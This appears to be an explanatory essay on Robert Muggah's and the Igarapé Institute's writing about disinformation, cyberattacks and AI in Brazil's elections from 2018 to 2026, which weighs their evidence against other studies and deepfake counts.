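# Robert Muggah on AI, disinformation, cyber threats and election integrity

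## Who is Robert Muggah, and why does he write about Brazilian elections?

Robert Muggah is a Canadian political scientist who works on security, cities and digital technology. He co-founded the Igarapé Institute, a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, and the SecDev Group, a cybersecurity and digital risk firm. Since 2020 he has written, usually with co-authors, about false information in Brazil's elections, and since 2023 about how governments should handle artificial intelligence (AI). The institute has also published studies of Brazilian elections that do not list him as an author, so his views need to be distinguished carefully from those of his colleagues.

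### Career and clients

Muggah studied armed violence before he wrote about elections. Born in Toronto in 1974, he directed research from 2000 to 2011 at the Small Arms Survey, a Geneva project that tracks guns and the harm they do, according to his biography at Small Wars Journal. He earned his doctorate at Oxford during those years. He and his wife, Ilona Szabó de Carvalho, founded the Igarapé Institute in 2010 or 2011 (accounts differ), and its early programmes covered policing, drug policy, development and cybersecurity. He seems to have come to elections through the cybersecurity work. Louise Marie Hurel, who co-wrote the institute's 2018 paper on how Brazil should govern cybersecurity, also co-wrote Muggah's 2020 article on election falsehoods.

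His other organisation, SecDev, is a business, which the institute's page *Robert Muggah* describes as a data science company "committed to detecting and deterring cyber threats". A founder of such a company has a commercial reason to think the threats are large. His warnings may still be right, but this is a good reason to check them against figures from people who don't sell protection.

The World Economic Forum's biography, *Robert Muggah*, lists ByteDance, Google and Meta among the companies he has advised over two decades, along with the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and several UN agencies. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and ByteDance built TikTok. These are most of the networks Brazilian campaigns use online. When Muggah writes about content moderation (a platform's decisions to remove, label, demote or leave up what its users post),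 or about how far the law should hold platforms responsible, he is writing about companies he has advised. The biography gives no dates, fees or subjects for this work, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of it overlapped with his election writing. The institute also won a grant in 2014 from Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman.

The Igarapé Institute has still criticised the platforms. Its November 2023 bulletin, *The growing threat of disinformation and misinformation in Latin America*, says that social media companies police abuse in English far more carefully than in Portuguese. The institute is less consistent about disclosure. Muggah's October 2025 bulletin discusses the behaviour of a Google model, but its author note mentions only that he co-founded the institute.

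### From street protests to election falsehoods

The Igarapé Institute's first study in this line, *Black Bloc Rising* (2013), which it produced with the SecDev Foundation, dealt with protest. In June 2013 a dispute over transport fares grew into demonstrations in more than 350 Brazilian cities, and masked anarchists under the name Black Bloc became their most visible fringe. Researchers collected everything on 51 public Facebook pages up to mid-August: 74,087 posts, about 160,000 comments and 1.45 million likes. They found that 90% of the users had interacted with the pages only once, and that Facebook activity mostly followed events in the street instead of driving them.

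Ten years later the institute cited this study in a passage that dates Brazil's wave of political disinformation to the 2013 protests. The study alone cannot support that date, because its researchers counted posts, likes and connections but did not check how much of the material was false.

Muggah next wrote about cyberattacks. In *Deconstructing cyber security in Brazil*, Diniz, Muggah and Glenny (2014) argued that the country had misjudged the threat. They wrote that the most serious and widespread danger was theft from banks, firms and consumers, yet the government had given the army a central role and left the federal police short of resources. They called this "securitisation", a term from international relations for what happens when a state treats an issue as a matter of survival and so justifies measures it could not otherwise defend. They gave the example of the army's cyber-defence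 centre and the national intelligence agency, which had both built systems to monitor social media after the 2013 protests. Muggah had made the same argument alone a few weeks earlier in *Brazil doubles down on cyber security* (2014). At that point he worried about what the state might do to citizens in the name of protecting them, a concern that is relevant to his later work with colleagues on judges who order posts removed from the internet.

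The institute continued the cybersecurity series without him, publishing Hurel and Lobato's *A Strategy for Cybersecurity Governance in Brazil* in 2018. By then that year's presidential campaign was under way. Michelotti and Dourado (2026) treat it as the country's tipping point for information manipulation in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*. Muggah, Hurel and P. A. Francisco wrote about the subject in November 2020, days before Brazil's 5,570 municipalities voted. In their article, *Misinformation Is Threatening Brazil's Elections, Too*, which is also on the institute's website, they looked beyond the local races to the 2022 presidential election.

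Most of what Muggah has published on Brazilian elections since then is commentary written close to the event. He and Mac Margolis, a journalist who has covered Brazil for decades, published an article with openDemocracy three days after the first round in October 2022. His solo piece "An Insurrection Foretold", listed on Project Syndicate's page *Robert Muggah*, came out the day after rioters stormed the government buildings in Brasília in January 2023. These articles record his views at the time and use measurements made by other people.

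### Who signed what

The main source of data is the Igarapé Institute's *Disinformation Pulse* of April 2023, by Taboada, Assis, de Alkmim and Godoy. It covers trends since 2014 and, in more detail, the campaign of August to October 2022. The institute worked on it with Democracia em Xeque, a research group that studies threats to democracy. Ireland's foreign ministry supported the research. Muggah is not one of its authors.

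Neither the November 2023 bulletin nor the institute's web page for it names an author. In the bulletin's first note, the institute thanks Margolis, as a researcher, and Maria Eduarda de Assis, as a legal adviser, for their contributions. The institute does sometimes credit Muggah in this series, and named him as author in the first footnote of *An inflection point in the AI race* (2025). It is therefore safer to treat the 2023 bulletin as the institute's position, though Muggah may well share it.

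These texts also draw on one another. The Brazilian part of the bulletin is an updated version of the *Disinformation Pulse*, according to one of its notes. The bulletin also cites an article by Muggah and Margolis for one comparison between the two camps' video posts in 2022. A claim that appears in all three may therefore rest on a single piece of monitoring.

| Date | Text | Signed by | Publisher |
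|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | *Black Bloc Rising* | No named author | Igarapé Institute and SecDev Foundation |
| December 2014 | *Deconstructing cyber security in Brazil* | Diniz, Muggah and Glenny | Igarapé Institute |
| 12 November 2020 | *Misinformation Is Threatening Brazil's Elections, Too* | Muggah, Hurel and Francisco | Americas Quarterly |
| 5 October 2022 | "Why disinformation could prove decisive in Brazil's election" | Muggah and Margolis | openDemocracy |
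| 9 January 2023 | "An Insurrection Foretold" | Muggah | Project Syndicate |
| 30 January 2023 | "Brazil breaks new ground in the global fight against fake news" | Muggah and Margolis | openDemocracy |
| 2 February 2023 | "Disinformation and Consequences in Brazil" | Muggah and Margolis | Context (Reuters) |
| 2 March 2023 | "AI and the Global South" | Muggah and co-authors | Project Syndicate |
| April 2023 | *Disinformation Pulse* | Taboada, Assis, de Alkmim and Godoy | Igarapé Institute |
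| November 2023 | *The growing threat of disinformation and misinformation in Latin America* | No named author | Igarapé Institute |
| October 2025 | *An inflection point in the AI race* | Muggah | Igarapé Institute |

The last rows show the shift towards AI. Muggah says he set up an international task force on AI ethics and safety in 2022. In "AI and the Global South" he and his co-authors worried that predictive tools would spread before anyone had rules for them, and in 2024 he wrote about the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI for The Global Observatory. The October 2025 bulletin covers arms races, electricity and the chance of human extinction. It touches on elections only indirectly, when he warns that generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request) is damaging democratic norms through mass disinformation and deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings or images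 of people saying or doing things they did not.

That bulletin appears to be his latest work to touch on the subject. The World Economic Forum's list of his recent articles includes pieces from 2026 on the Iran war, El Niño and the race to build human-level AI, but none on elections. His views on AI and voting therefore predate Brazil's October 2026 general election.

### How Brazil votes, and who is in charge

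Brazilians elect a president, state governors and Congress every four years, and mayors and city councils two years later. If no presidential candidate wins more than half of the valid votes, the top two meet in a runoff. In 2022 Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, of the left-wing Workers' Party, beat the far-right incumbent, Jair Bolsonaro, in a runoff. Nicola puts the 2026 electorate at 155 million in *Brazil's Ambitious AI Electoral Framework Confronts a Test*. The first round was on 4 October, and The Rio Times gave 25 October as the runoff date in *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026).

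All of Brazil has voted on machines since 2000. The voter types a candidate's number on a keypad, checks the photograph that appears and presses a button to confirm. The machines have no internet connection. When the polls close, each one prints a slip with its totals, which party observers can compare with the results published centrally. An attack on an official website can cause delay and embarrassment, but it doesn't change the slips.

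The voting machines do not produce a paper record of each vote, so nobody can recount ballots by hand. Bolsonaro and his supporters based their case on this missing record. They never substantiated their claim that someone had rigged the machines, but they could make people doubt the result without proof.

They accused the Superior Electoral Court, known by its Portuguese initials, TSE. The TSE runs national elections, issues binding rules for campaigns (including rules on AI) and judges the cases that follow. In many democracies these jobs are split among an electoral agency, a legislature or regulator, and the ordinary courts. Many of the falsehoods concern the TSE's own conduct, so its judges rule on accusations against themselves. The court has power over candidates as well as posts, and in 2023 it barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030 over his attacks on the voting system.

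The TSE has seven members, three of whom also sit on the Supreme Court (STF). One of those three serves as president for at most two years at a time, so the presidency changes from one election to the next. Alexandre de Moraes, whose orders against platforms and users made him Brazil's best-known judge, took over in August 2022. Cármen Lúcia was president in January 2026, when OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Chief Warns of AI-Driven Disinformation Risks for 2026 Elections* (2026) reported her concern about the coming campaign. Kassio Nunes Marques, whom Bolsonaro appointed to the Supreme Court, had succeeded her by the time The Brazilian Report published *Chief electoral justice puts AI on notice*.

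The Supreme Court matters in its own right because it decides what the constitution allows. The main question before it on this subject was whether Article 19 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, was constitutional. As written, the article made a platform liable for a user's post only if the platform had disobeyed a court order to remove it. The justices were still weighing the question in November 2023, when the institute published its bulletin.

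### Phones, trust and three kinds of bad information

According to the 2023 bulletin, Brazil has 182 million internet users, up from 103 million ten years earlier, and 221 million mobile phones for 203 million people. Brazilian social media users spend an average of three hours and 49 minutes a day on social media, compared with two hours and 31 minutes worldwide.

The channel that worries people most has changed. Mass messaging on WhatsApp marked the 2018 presidential race, and videos and livestreams marked the next one, according to The Brazilian Report's *Once a trailblazer in electoral AI rules, Brazil is now falling behind*. WhatsApp is hard to study because its messages are private and encrypted, so a team that collects public posts, as the institute did in 2013, sees little of what people forward to relatives and church groups.

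Low trust is the other condition the institute stresses. It cites a 2022 Ipsos survey in which 19% of Brazilians said they trusted the government, and concludes that this leaves the country exposed to unreliable news. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Bolsonaro was president that year, so the distrustful majority must have included many of his opponents, and trust in "the government" is different from trust in the electoral court or the vote count.

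The bulletin also has a short glossary, taken from Media Defence, a legal charity for journalists. Disinformation is false or deliberately deceptive information meant to manipulate public opinion. Misinformation is inaccurate information that does harm, though the person sharing it may believe it. Malinformation is a partial truth that misleads when presented as the whole truth. Other writers often use "malinformation" for true information released to hurt someone, such as a private letter. The institute's umbrella term, "digital harms", covers all three, along with online abuse and incitement.

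Disinformation differs from misinformation in what the sender knows, which makes the distinction hard to apply. A made-up story about a rigged voting machine is disinformation when a campaign invents it and misinformation when someone who believes it passes it on, but the two posts look identical to anyone counting them. Muggah himself has used the terms loosely. The 2020 article has "misinformation" in its headline, but its text describes "misleading and deceptive digital propaganda", which would be disinformation under the later glossary.

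## What did he and the institute find in Brazil's elections?

Muggah and the Igarapé Institute have written about the elections of 2018, 2020 and 2022, but they published systematic monitoring of only the 2022 election. For the other two they relied mostly on other people's counts, a parliamentary inquiry and individual examples, so their evidence is thinnest for 2018, when Bolsonaro won.

### 2018: doubts about the vote go online

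The institute's longest account is the *Disinformation Pulse* report *Reviewing the Impacts of Disinformation in Brazil's 2022 Elections* (2023), by Taboada, Assis and colleagues. An endnote credits Muggah, Margolis and Renata Giannini with "editorial oversight and inputs". Taboada and colleagues call 2018 a turning point, when smears against opposition candidates and journalists spread alongside claims that the voting machines were unreliable, and at times overwhelmed the electoral courts.

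Their figures come from the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a Brazilian university. Researchers there found 1.1 million tweets suggesting fraud in the voting machines before the first round of the 2018 election. They also found that Facebook posts with links casting doubt on the electoral system rose from 10,083 in 2014 to 12,557 in 2016 and 32,052 in 2018. Nobody has a comparable count for WhatsApp, but in 2020 Muggah, Hurel and Francisco, all then at the Igarapé Institute, named its bulk mailings as one of the main forces that divided voters in 2018.

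The same three authors described a "hate cabinet" run by Carlos Bolsonaro, one of the president's sons. They wrote that a parliamentary inquiry had exposed the group, which "supposedly" oversaw a network of blogs and profiles that spread disinformation and threatened opponents. Investigations were still under way. By November 2023 the Igarapé Institute had dropped the "supposedly" and wrote that the inquiry had traced much of the Bolsonaro camp's campaign material to this group, citing only the 2020 article.

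### 2020: two attacks on the electoral court

Muggah had been writing about cyberattacks for six years by then, but not about attacks on elections. In 2014, Diniz and colleagues saw theft as the main threat. They also listed hacktivism (hacking as political protest) and foreign espionage, and complained that hardly anyone had studied who the attackers were or what they wanted. In *Brazil's Cybersecurity Conundrum*, Muggah and Glenny noted that more than 43% of the country's web users banked online, which helps explain why they worried about theft.

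A later case was closer to what happened in 2020. In *Brazil struggles with effective cyber-crime response*, Muggah and Thompson described how the group Anonymous Brasil attacked state and municipal websites hours before the Rio Olympics opened in August 2016. The group used distributed denial of service, in which many computers send a site more requests than it can answer, so visitors cannot get through. This does not require stealing or altering anything. The group claimed to have crashed five sites.

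In November 2020 the TSE suffered both an attack of this kind and a break-in. According to Taboada and colleagues, an intruder breached a TSE server, took court officials' personal data and published it on the day of the first round. Someone also tried to shut down the court's systems by overloading them, but the court quickly stopped the attempt.

Neither attack affected the vote. The stolen data concerned staff, and a flood of traffic cannot reach voting machines that are offline. But Bolsonaro's supporters could now mislead people by saying, truthfully, that somebody had hacked the electoral court on election day and leaving out what the hacker had taken. The institute calls this malinformation. It is harder to rebut than a false claim because the court has to confirm the hack before it can explain why the hack did not matter.

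This is the clearest case in the institute's work of a cyberattack feeding disinformation, but nobody there measured the effect. Taboada and colleagues cite the court's announcement and a newspaper report, but they do not count the posts that mentioned the breach. They also cannot tell whether the attackers wanted to discredit the election or merely show off.

Muggah pointed to a different attack at the time. His openDemocracy article of 23 November 2020, *Digital misinformation not only threatens Brazil's 2020 municipal elections, it undermines democracy* (2020), blames rumours of a rigged vote on a "massive cyber-attack" earlier that month against the Superior Court of Justice, a different court that does not run elections. openDemocracy's page names only Muggah, while the institute's copy credits Muggah, Augusto and Hurel (2020); Augusto is the Francisco of the earlier article. The dates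 suggest that the two attacks were separate incidents. The most popular hashtags on voting day were the Portuguese for "election fraud" and "vote on paper", and it is hard to know which attack, if either, prompted them.

### Was 2020 better or worse than 2018?

Days before the 2020 vote, Muggah, Hurel and Francisco warned of a "tidal wave" of misleading propaganda. They cited roughly 3,400 Facebook posts that slandered Rio de Janeiro's former mayor Eduardo Paes in under two weeks and drew over a million interactions. In São Paulo, the campaign of Celso Russomanno, whom Bolsonaro supported, shared a video falsely linking the left-wing candidate Guilherme Boulos to a collapsed building. The fact-checking agency Aos Fatos judged 4,675 of 44,052 Facebook posts about the São Paulo race from the last week of October to be fake, or about 11%. More than half of the fake posts concerned Boulos.

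It isn't clear that any of this worked. Russomanno finished behind Boulos, and only 14 of the 58 candidates Bolsonaro backed won in the first round. In the openDemocracy article, Muggah and his co-authors judged that there had been less disinformation than in 2018, and partly credited public institutions and platforms. But in 2023 the Igarapé Institute wrote that bad information "rose sharply in the 2018 campaign and again in the 2020 municipal race".

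The FGV figures mostly support the earlier judgement. Researchers found 17,958 Facebook posts doubting the electoral system in 2020, 56% of the 2018 total. But their count stopped in mid-October, a month before the vote and before either cyberattack, so it misses the busiest weeks. Matching the 2018 total would have required about 14,000 more posts by the end of the year, which is possible but only with a very large surge.

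The institute's claim makes more sense if 2020 is compared with 2016, the previous municipal election year. The 2020 count was already 43% higher than the figure for all of 2016. This is arguably a fairer comparison than the one the institute made, because local races usually attract less national argument than presidential ones.

### How the institute monitored 2022

During the 2022 campaign, the institute's partner, Democracia em Xeque, tracked what people posted. Every two weeks, the institute's researchers reviewed these findings, sorted them by theme and published a short bulletin. The April 2023 report combines the results for August to October.

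Taboada and colleagues list the platforms they examined as Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Telegram, TikTok and Gettr, a small network popular with the right. They do not list YouTube, though the report's introduction mentions it and they draw conclusions about it. To be included, a post had to concern the election, come from a set of "pre-selected disinformation actors" with political weight, and be among the week's top posts on its platform by shares, likes or views. The researchers then assigned each case to one of four narratives.

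| Narrative | August | September | October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce trust in the electoral system | 41 | 53 | 204 | 298 |
| Discredit political opponents | 45 | 33 | 161 | 239 |
| Attack democratic institutions | 49 | 47 | 101 | 197 |
| Move core supporters to act | 33 | 29 | 115 | 177 |
| All cases | 168 | 162 | 581 | 911 |

The main finding is that the attacks shifted from democratic institutions in general toward the electoral system. Between August and October, cases against the electoral system grew from 24% to 35% of the total, while those against other institutions fell from 29% to 17%. The total more than tripled over that period, so the number of cases against other institutions still doubled, from 49 to 101.

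The result also depends on how the researchers defined their categories. They counted attacks on the TSE under "electoral system" and attacks on the Supreme Court under "institutions". Alexandre de Moraes sat on both courts, and they put all 54 cases aimed at him under "electoral system". When the TSE began ordering more posts removed in October, angry users turned on it, and each attack added to the electoral-system total even if it made no claim about the vote count.

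The annex supports this. Of the 298 cases in the first row, 105 were about the machines, paper ballots, or alleged fraud and incompetence by the TSE. Another 123 were attacks on the court or on Moraes, though some attacks on a judge are opinions rather than lies. The rest dealt with opinion polls and the role of soldiers and police.

None of the three sampling rules required a post to be false. The 911 cases include 35 attempts to reach religious voters and 50 comments on media regulation, a real policy dispute. The cases are better described as prominent messages from people the researchers already considered suspect than as disinformation.

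For the same reason, the data cannot show how common disinformation was. A sample limited to the most popular posts by known spreaders of disinformation will contain many examples, however few appear in an ordinary user's feed. By the annex's labels, 139 cases of personal attacks targeted Lula, his party or their allies and 12 targeted Bolsonaro's side, but the choice of actors may have produced some of that gap. The data also cannot support the report's claim that disinformation campaigns "expanded dramatically" in 2022, because the institute had not applied the same method in 2018 or 2020.

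One of the report's examples of online talk leading to violence is weaker still. Claims that opinion polls were untrustworthy rose from 3 cases in August to 15 in September, and shortly afterwards Bolsonaro supporters punched and kicked an interviewer for the polling firm Datafolha. One attacker may well have believed the claims, but a rise of twelve cases followed by one assault does not establish that the claims caused it.

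### More posts, fewer reactions

The institute also compared the political camps on Facebook from August to December 2022. It counted all posts about the election, whether true or false.

The left published 491,183 posts, which drew 217,605,851 interactions (likes, comments, shares and the like), or about 443 per post. The far right published fewer posts, 411,136, but they drew 361,252,816 interactions, or about 879 per post, almost twice the left's average.

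Taboada and colleagues take this as a sign that the far right was better at engaging supporters, and say it helps explain how so much disinformation reached voters. The first claim is reasonable, but the second does not follow, because popular posts are not necessarily false. A bigger audience may also explain much of the difference. The report's figures for February 2023 give Bolsonaro 57.8 million followers across four networks, about twice Lula's 26.6 million. This comparison is rough because it covers only the two leaders, and leaves out figures such as Felipe Neto, an influencer on the left with 78.6 million followers. Some of the response may also have come from automated accounts or from opponents arguing in the comments.

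Muggah overstated this finding when he wrote for a wider public. In *Disinformation and consequences in Brazil*, Muggah and Margolis (2023) cited institute research showing that far-right YouTube channels drew over a billion views late in the campaign and outposted Lula's supporters three to one. They added that the situation was "no different" on Facebook and Instagram. The far right did get more interactions on both networks, but the three-to-one figure counts posts, and the left posted more on Facebook overall and on Instagram throughout.

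### Did it change votes?

Between the two rounds of Brazil's 2022 election, Muggah and Margolis wrote in openDemocracy's *Why disinformation could prove decisive in Brazil's election* that fake news "likely helped Bolsonaro narrow the race". Six months later, Taboada and colleagues were more cautious, writing that "no one knows the full extent to which fake news sways elections". Muggah and Margolis both helped to oversee that report.

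Their evidence was that Bolsonaro had beaten the polls. Nine independent surveys had predicted a landslide for Lula in the first round, and he finished only about five points ahead, with just over 48%. But the polls could also have been wrong. Near the end of the openDemocracy article, Muggah and Margolis acknowledged that poor sampling and changing demographics "may well" have misled the pollsters. To show that false stories changed how people voted, a researcher would need to compare people who saw them with similar people who did not, and neither the article nor the institute's monitoring includes that comparison.

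In the article, Muggah and Margolis also pointed to evangelical voters, many of whom had moved from Lula to Bolsonaro in the preceding months. Politicians and pastors had spread a rumour that Lula would close churches, which Muggah and Margolis said "reached 142 million Twitter accounts". That number cannot be a count of Brazilians, since it is more than seven times the institute's own figure of 19 million Twitter users in Brazil in 2022.

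The Twitter figure may be what marketers call potential reach, the sum of the followers of every account that posted the rumour. If so, someone who follows ten of those accounts counts ten times, even if they saw none of the posts, and followers abroad count too. The rumour could still have been influential, especially if it spread through churches and WhatsApp, but the figure is no guide to how many voters saw it.

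Some of the religious campaigning used real material. PBS's *Facing electoral defeat, Brazil's president wages campaign for evangelical vote* (2022) describes a video that Michelle Bolsonaro, the president's wife, posted on Instagram. In it, a priest of Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion, and his sister shower Lula with popcorn. A hostile caption could turn the footage into a warning to evangelicals, and a fact-checker could not call the footage fake.

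### From fraud claims to the riot of 8 January 2023

The link between false claims and action is better documented after the vote. Within hours of Lula's victory on 30 October, truck drivers began to block roads, and the highway police reported as many as 320 roadblocks at once. The protesters expected the army to confirm the alleged fraud and cancel the result.

Their claims were also spreading abroad in English. DFRLab's *Election fraud narratives surge on Brazilian Twitter following Bolsonaro defeat* (2022) tracks the hashtag #BrazilWasStolen, which drew nearly 750,000 mentions on 4 November and had passed 1.5 million five days later. Most tweets from the 1,000 most active accounts appeared within three to five seconds of each other, and about a tenth of the accounts using the hashtag were new since the runoff. The researchers saw signs of coordination but could not prove it. If the activity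 was coordinated, the totals exaggerate how many people were angry.

Bolsonaro's Liberal Party took the claims to the electoral court, the TSE, and asked it to cancel the runoff votes from 279,000 machines. The party did not question the first round, in which it had won the most seats in the lower house. The court refused and fined the party 22.9 million reais for bad faith. Meanwhile, Bolsonaro's supporters camped outside army bases and called on the soldiers to intervene. The defence ministry put their number at about 5,000 in early January.

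Videos and flyers calling people to Brasília circulated openly for days on TikTok, YouTube and public WhatsApp and Telegram groups, with departure points, times and packing lists, according to the American magazine Mother Jones. The Brazilian Report (2023) found that one of the organisers' code words was "Selma's party". Brazil's intelligence agency warned of violence before the crowd stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace on 8 January.

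Muggah (2023) published "An Insurrection Foretold" the day after the riot. He argued that the riot was "no spontaneous 'accident'", because calls for a coup had circulated on far-right social media for months and "sky-rocketed" in the final days, though he gave no figures for the rise. He blamed Bolsonaro and his circle for years of false claims about rigged voting machines. He called the attack the gravest threat to Brazilian democracy since the 1964 coup, although most of the rioters were amateurs who stopped to take selfies.

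The title *An Insurrection Foretold* suggests foresight, and Muggah can claim some because in May 2022 he published a Foreign Policy article headed "Bolsonaro is already undermining Brazil's coming election". In *An Insurrection Foretold* he discussed complicit police and argued that social media speeds up a loss of faith in institutions, especially when elected leaders encourage it, so he did not attribute everything to the internet.

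Independent research broadly supports his account. In *The Insurrectionist Playbook*, Bastos and Recuero (2023) studied Bolsonaro and the National Congress and found that false claims of electoral fraud were the core of the campaign to overturn the result. Their findings also suggest that the campaign failed because support shrank to Bolsonaro's most committed followers.

A survey taken a few days after the riot found that just under 40% of Brazilians believed Bolsonaro had won. That is tens of millions of people, compared with a few thousand in the camps. This false belief may have been necessary for the riot, but very few who held it took part. The camps, the organised transport and the hope of military help probably mattered as much as the belief did.

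The Igarapé Institute's digital security team also studied offline harm, examining 3,088 attacks on "civic space" from January 2021 to December 2022, a period that ended a week before the riot. These were acts that restrict people's ability to organise, interact and influence public policy. In its November 2023 bulletin, the institute reported that fake news was the largest single driver, at 37% of the sample, or roughly 1,140 incidents. It did not explain how the team decided that a false story had driven an attack rather than just accompanied it.

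## How does he think AI raises the danger, and do later elections bear him out?

The Igarapé Institute's main argument about AI, made in a short passage of the same November 2023 bulletin, is that AI makes false content cheaper to produce, more convincing and easier to aim at chosen groups, and lets people sell deception as a service. The claims Muggah has signed himself, in a co-written article from March 2023 and his own bulletin from October 2025, are shorter and more general.

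Later elections support part of Muggah's view. Brazilians posted hundreds of campaign deepfakes in 2026, but researchers had found only scattered cases in 2024, and nobody has shown that AI changed the result in either year.

### Four ways AI could help a deceiver

The argument about cost is that a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can write thousands of differently worded posts for very little money. Before generative AI, anyone who wanted that many had to pay people to write them or settle for bots that repeated one slogan. *IO Factory* (2026), a paper that simulates influence campaigns on a computer, describes the older methods as expensive, slow and hard to scale. The saving matters most to people who could not afford such a campaign before, such as a candidate for a small town's council.

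AI can also make disinformation more convincing. A voter who would laugh at a clumsy photo montage may believe a fake recording of a candidate's voice. Because a model can rewrite a message repeatedly, a campaign can tailor it to each audience. It could send one version of the 2022 rumour that Lula would close churches to Pentecostals and another to Catholics, each in familiar language.

In "disinformation-as-a-service", a contractor with the tools and skills runs a disinformation campaign for a client who has neither. This also puts some distance between the client and the lies, which makes it harder for a court to connect the lies to a candidate.

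The institute's only example for these points was Hollywood, not an election. AI fakes had already upset arguments about copyright and royalties there, and the institute predicted that they "will do the same for electoral politics". It also saw AI as amplifying existing problems, mainly people's reliance on social media for news and their weakening support for democracy. It cited a 2023 poll by Latinobarómetro, a regional survey organisation, in which 43% of Latin Americans aged 16 to 25 preferred democracy to authoritarianism, compared with 55% of those aged 61 and over. If AI mainly amplifies existing problems, the same tools could do much more damage in some countries than in others.

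The argument leaves out distribution. AI can make false videos cheaper, more realistic and better targeted, but they still have to reach people, and the bulletin's own evidence suggests this was already easy. Before the 2022 election, the campaign group Global Witness sent Meta ten advertisements in Portuguese containing blatant election falsehoods, and Meta approved all ten. In a second test, three weeks before the vote, it approved four of the ten. If crude lies could pass Meta's checks, deceivers were probably not held back by the difficulty of making convincing ones.

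### What Muggah has said himself

*AI and the Global South* came out in March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT. Muggah and his two co-authors wrote that the chatbot had gained 100 million monthly users within weeks, and that many of them had "doubtless already experienced its dark side", including insults, threats, disinformation and "a demonstrated ability to write malicious code". The institute's copy names only Muggah as author. His co-authors were Gordon LaForge of New America, an American think tank, and Gabriella Seiler, whom Project Syndicate's *Gabriella Seiler* page describes as a consultant at the institute and a partner and director at Kunumi, a Brazilian AI company.

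That list mentioned disinformation only in passing. The article's main subject was "predictive" AI, tools that use past data to estimate the likelihood of future events. The *Gordon LaForge* page of The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper that reprinted the article, summarizes it as a warning that such tools will strengthen surveillance by authoritarian regimes. This extends Muggah's 2014 concern about states monitoring social media.

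He and his co-authors put ChatGPT in the same category. A chatbot does work by predicting the next word, but this grouping blurs two different dangers. A police force can use AI to watch citizens by forecasting crime, while a campaign worker can use it to deceive them by forging a speech. A rule that deals with one danger may do nothing about the other.

The emphasis on prediction probably came from the 2022 Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics for Security and Development. Its 15 members included technologists, lawyers, activists and a Nobel laureate. Their guide for governments, *Responsible and Safe AI*, which the Igarapé Institute published with New America, offers general advice on adopting, governing and securing AI.

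The remark about malicious code connects AI with Muggah's older subject, cyberattacks. An AI system that writes such code could help an unskilled attacker attempt a break-in like the one at the electoral court in 2020. It would help less with flooding a website with traffic, which already takes little skill. Neither attack would reach the offline voting machines, so the more likely harm is further malinformation of the kind the 2020 breach made possible.

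In 2023 the institute mostly made predictions, but by October 2025 Muggah's own bulletin described the damage to democratic norms as already under way. By then, elections had been held that could test this claim.

### A forecast used as evidence

In its endnotes, the institute cites only *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage and colleagues (February 2018), for its central claims about AI, including disinformation-as-a-service, targeting and lower costs. That report is partly a forecast, as its subtitle indicates, and it appeared more than four years before ChatGPT. It can show that specialists expected this kind of misuse, but it can't support the institute's 2023 claim that language models "are ushering in a new era" of it.

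The Brazilian figures in the bulletin don't supply the missing evidence, because the institute's 2022 monitoring did not record whether anyone had used AI to make the posts. The campaign also ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. Brazil's years of fraud claims, the roadblocks and the riot in Brasília therefore show how much people could do with ordinary video, text and livestreams. This makes Brazil a good example of the conditions AI might amplify, but also a reason to doubt that AI is the most important factor.

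### 2024: fewer fakes than people feared

More people voted in 2024 than in any earlier year, and many commentators expected large numbers of deepfakes. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, counted 215 incidents across elections in 50 countries, or about four per country. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes from that year and found no intention to deceive in 39 of them.

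The closest study of Brazil reached a similar conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity*, Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) examined the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico for the Getulio Vargas Foundation and International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. They used news articles, the foundation's earlier reports and its continuous monitoring of social media. They found that Brazilians had used AI less than expected in that year's municipal elections, and that it "probably had little impact on the final results" in either country.

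Much of what they found was not disinformation. When the mayor of São Paulo, Ricardo Nunes, called his rival Tabata Amaral the "Barbie of politics", she posted a clip from the *Barbie* film with his face on Ken, which nobody would have taken for a real recording. Mayoral candidates in several state capitals used chatbots to explain their proposals, and regional electoral courts used them to answer voters' questions. In Mexico, some of the most prominent deepfakes were frauds that exploited the election to make money. In one, which Facebook users shared more than 2,000 times, a fake President López Obrador promoted an investment scheme.

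Becker Castellaro and colleagues accept most of the institute's reasoning about the technology. They agree that generative AI lowers costs, multiplies deceptive content, adapts it to particular groups and helps contractors who sell disinformation. They add that it makes foreign campaigns harder to detect, because a model can avoid the odd phrasing that used to give them away. But they disagree with the institute about what follows, drawing on research suggesting that false content persuades few people who were not already inclined to believe it. On this view, demand is the limit, because a committed partisan who already has ten false stories to share gains little from an eleventh. Many parties also do not want to campaign this way, however cheap it becomes.

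They also doubted that anyone could yet aim messages at individuals, because the models had no access to personal data about voters and had been trained mostly on English. Those limits apply to the models of the time, so they give little reason for confidence about later ones.

The 2024 results are less reassuring than they look, for two reasons. Brazil's races that year were municipal and attracted less money than a presidential contest, so campaigns had less reason to invest in elaborate fakes. Becker Castellaro and colleagues also did not measure votes, so their finding of little impact is a judgement. They think it would be "nearly impossible" to establish clear causal links in most cases. Muggah faces the same problem, because he would need such a link to show that AI deception is changing elections.

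### 2026: a national campaign with deepfakes

The general election of October 2026 was a better test, and the results were different. Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, tracked AI content through a project called VigIA. Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) reports that, two days before the first round, 554 of the 920 AI-made items Lupa had tracked were deepfakes. The count covered 40 days of campaigning, according to Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026), so it averaged about 14 deepfakes a day. Only 371 of the 920 items carried the label that Brazil's electoral rules require. By the eve of the runoff, Lupa's total had reached 1,423, and 54% had no label, The Rio Times reported.

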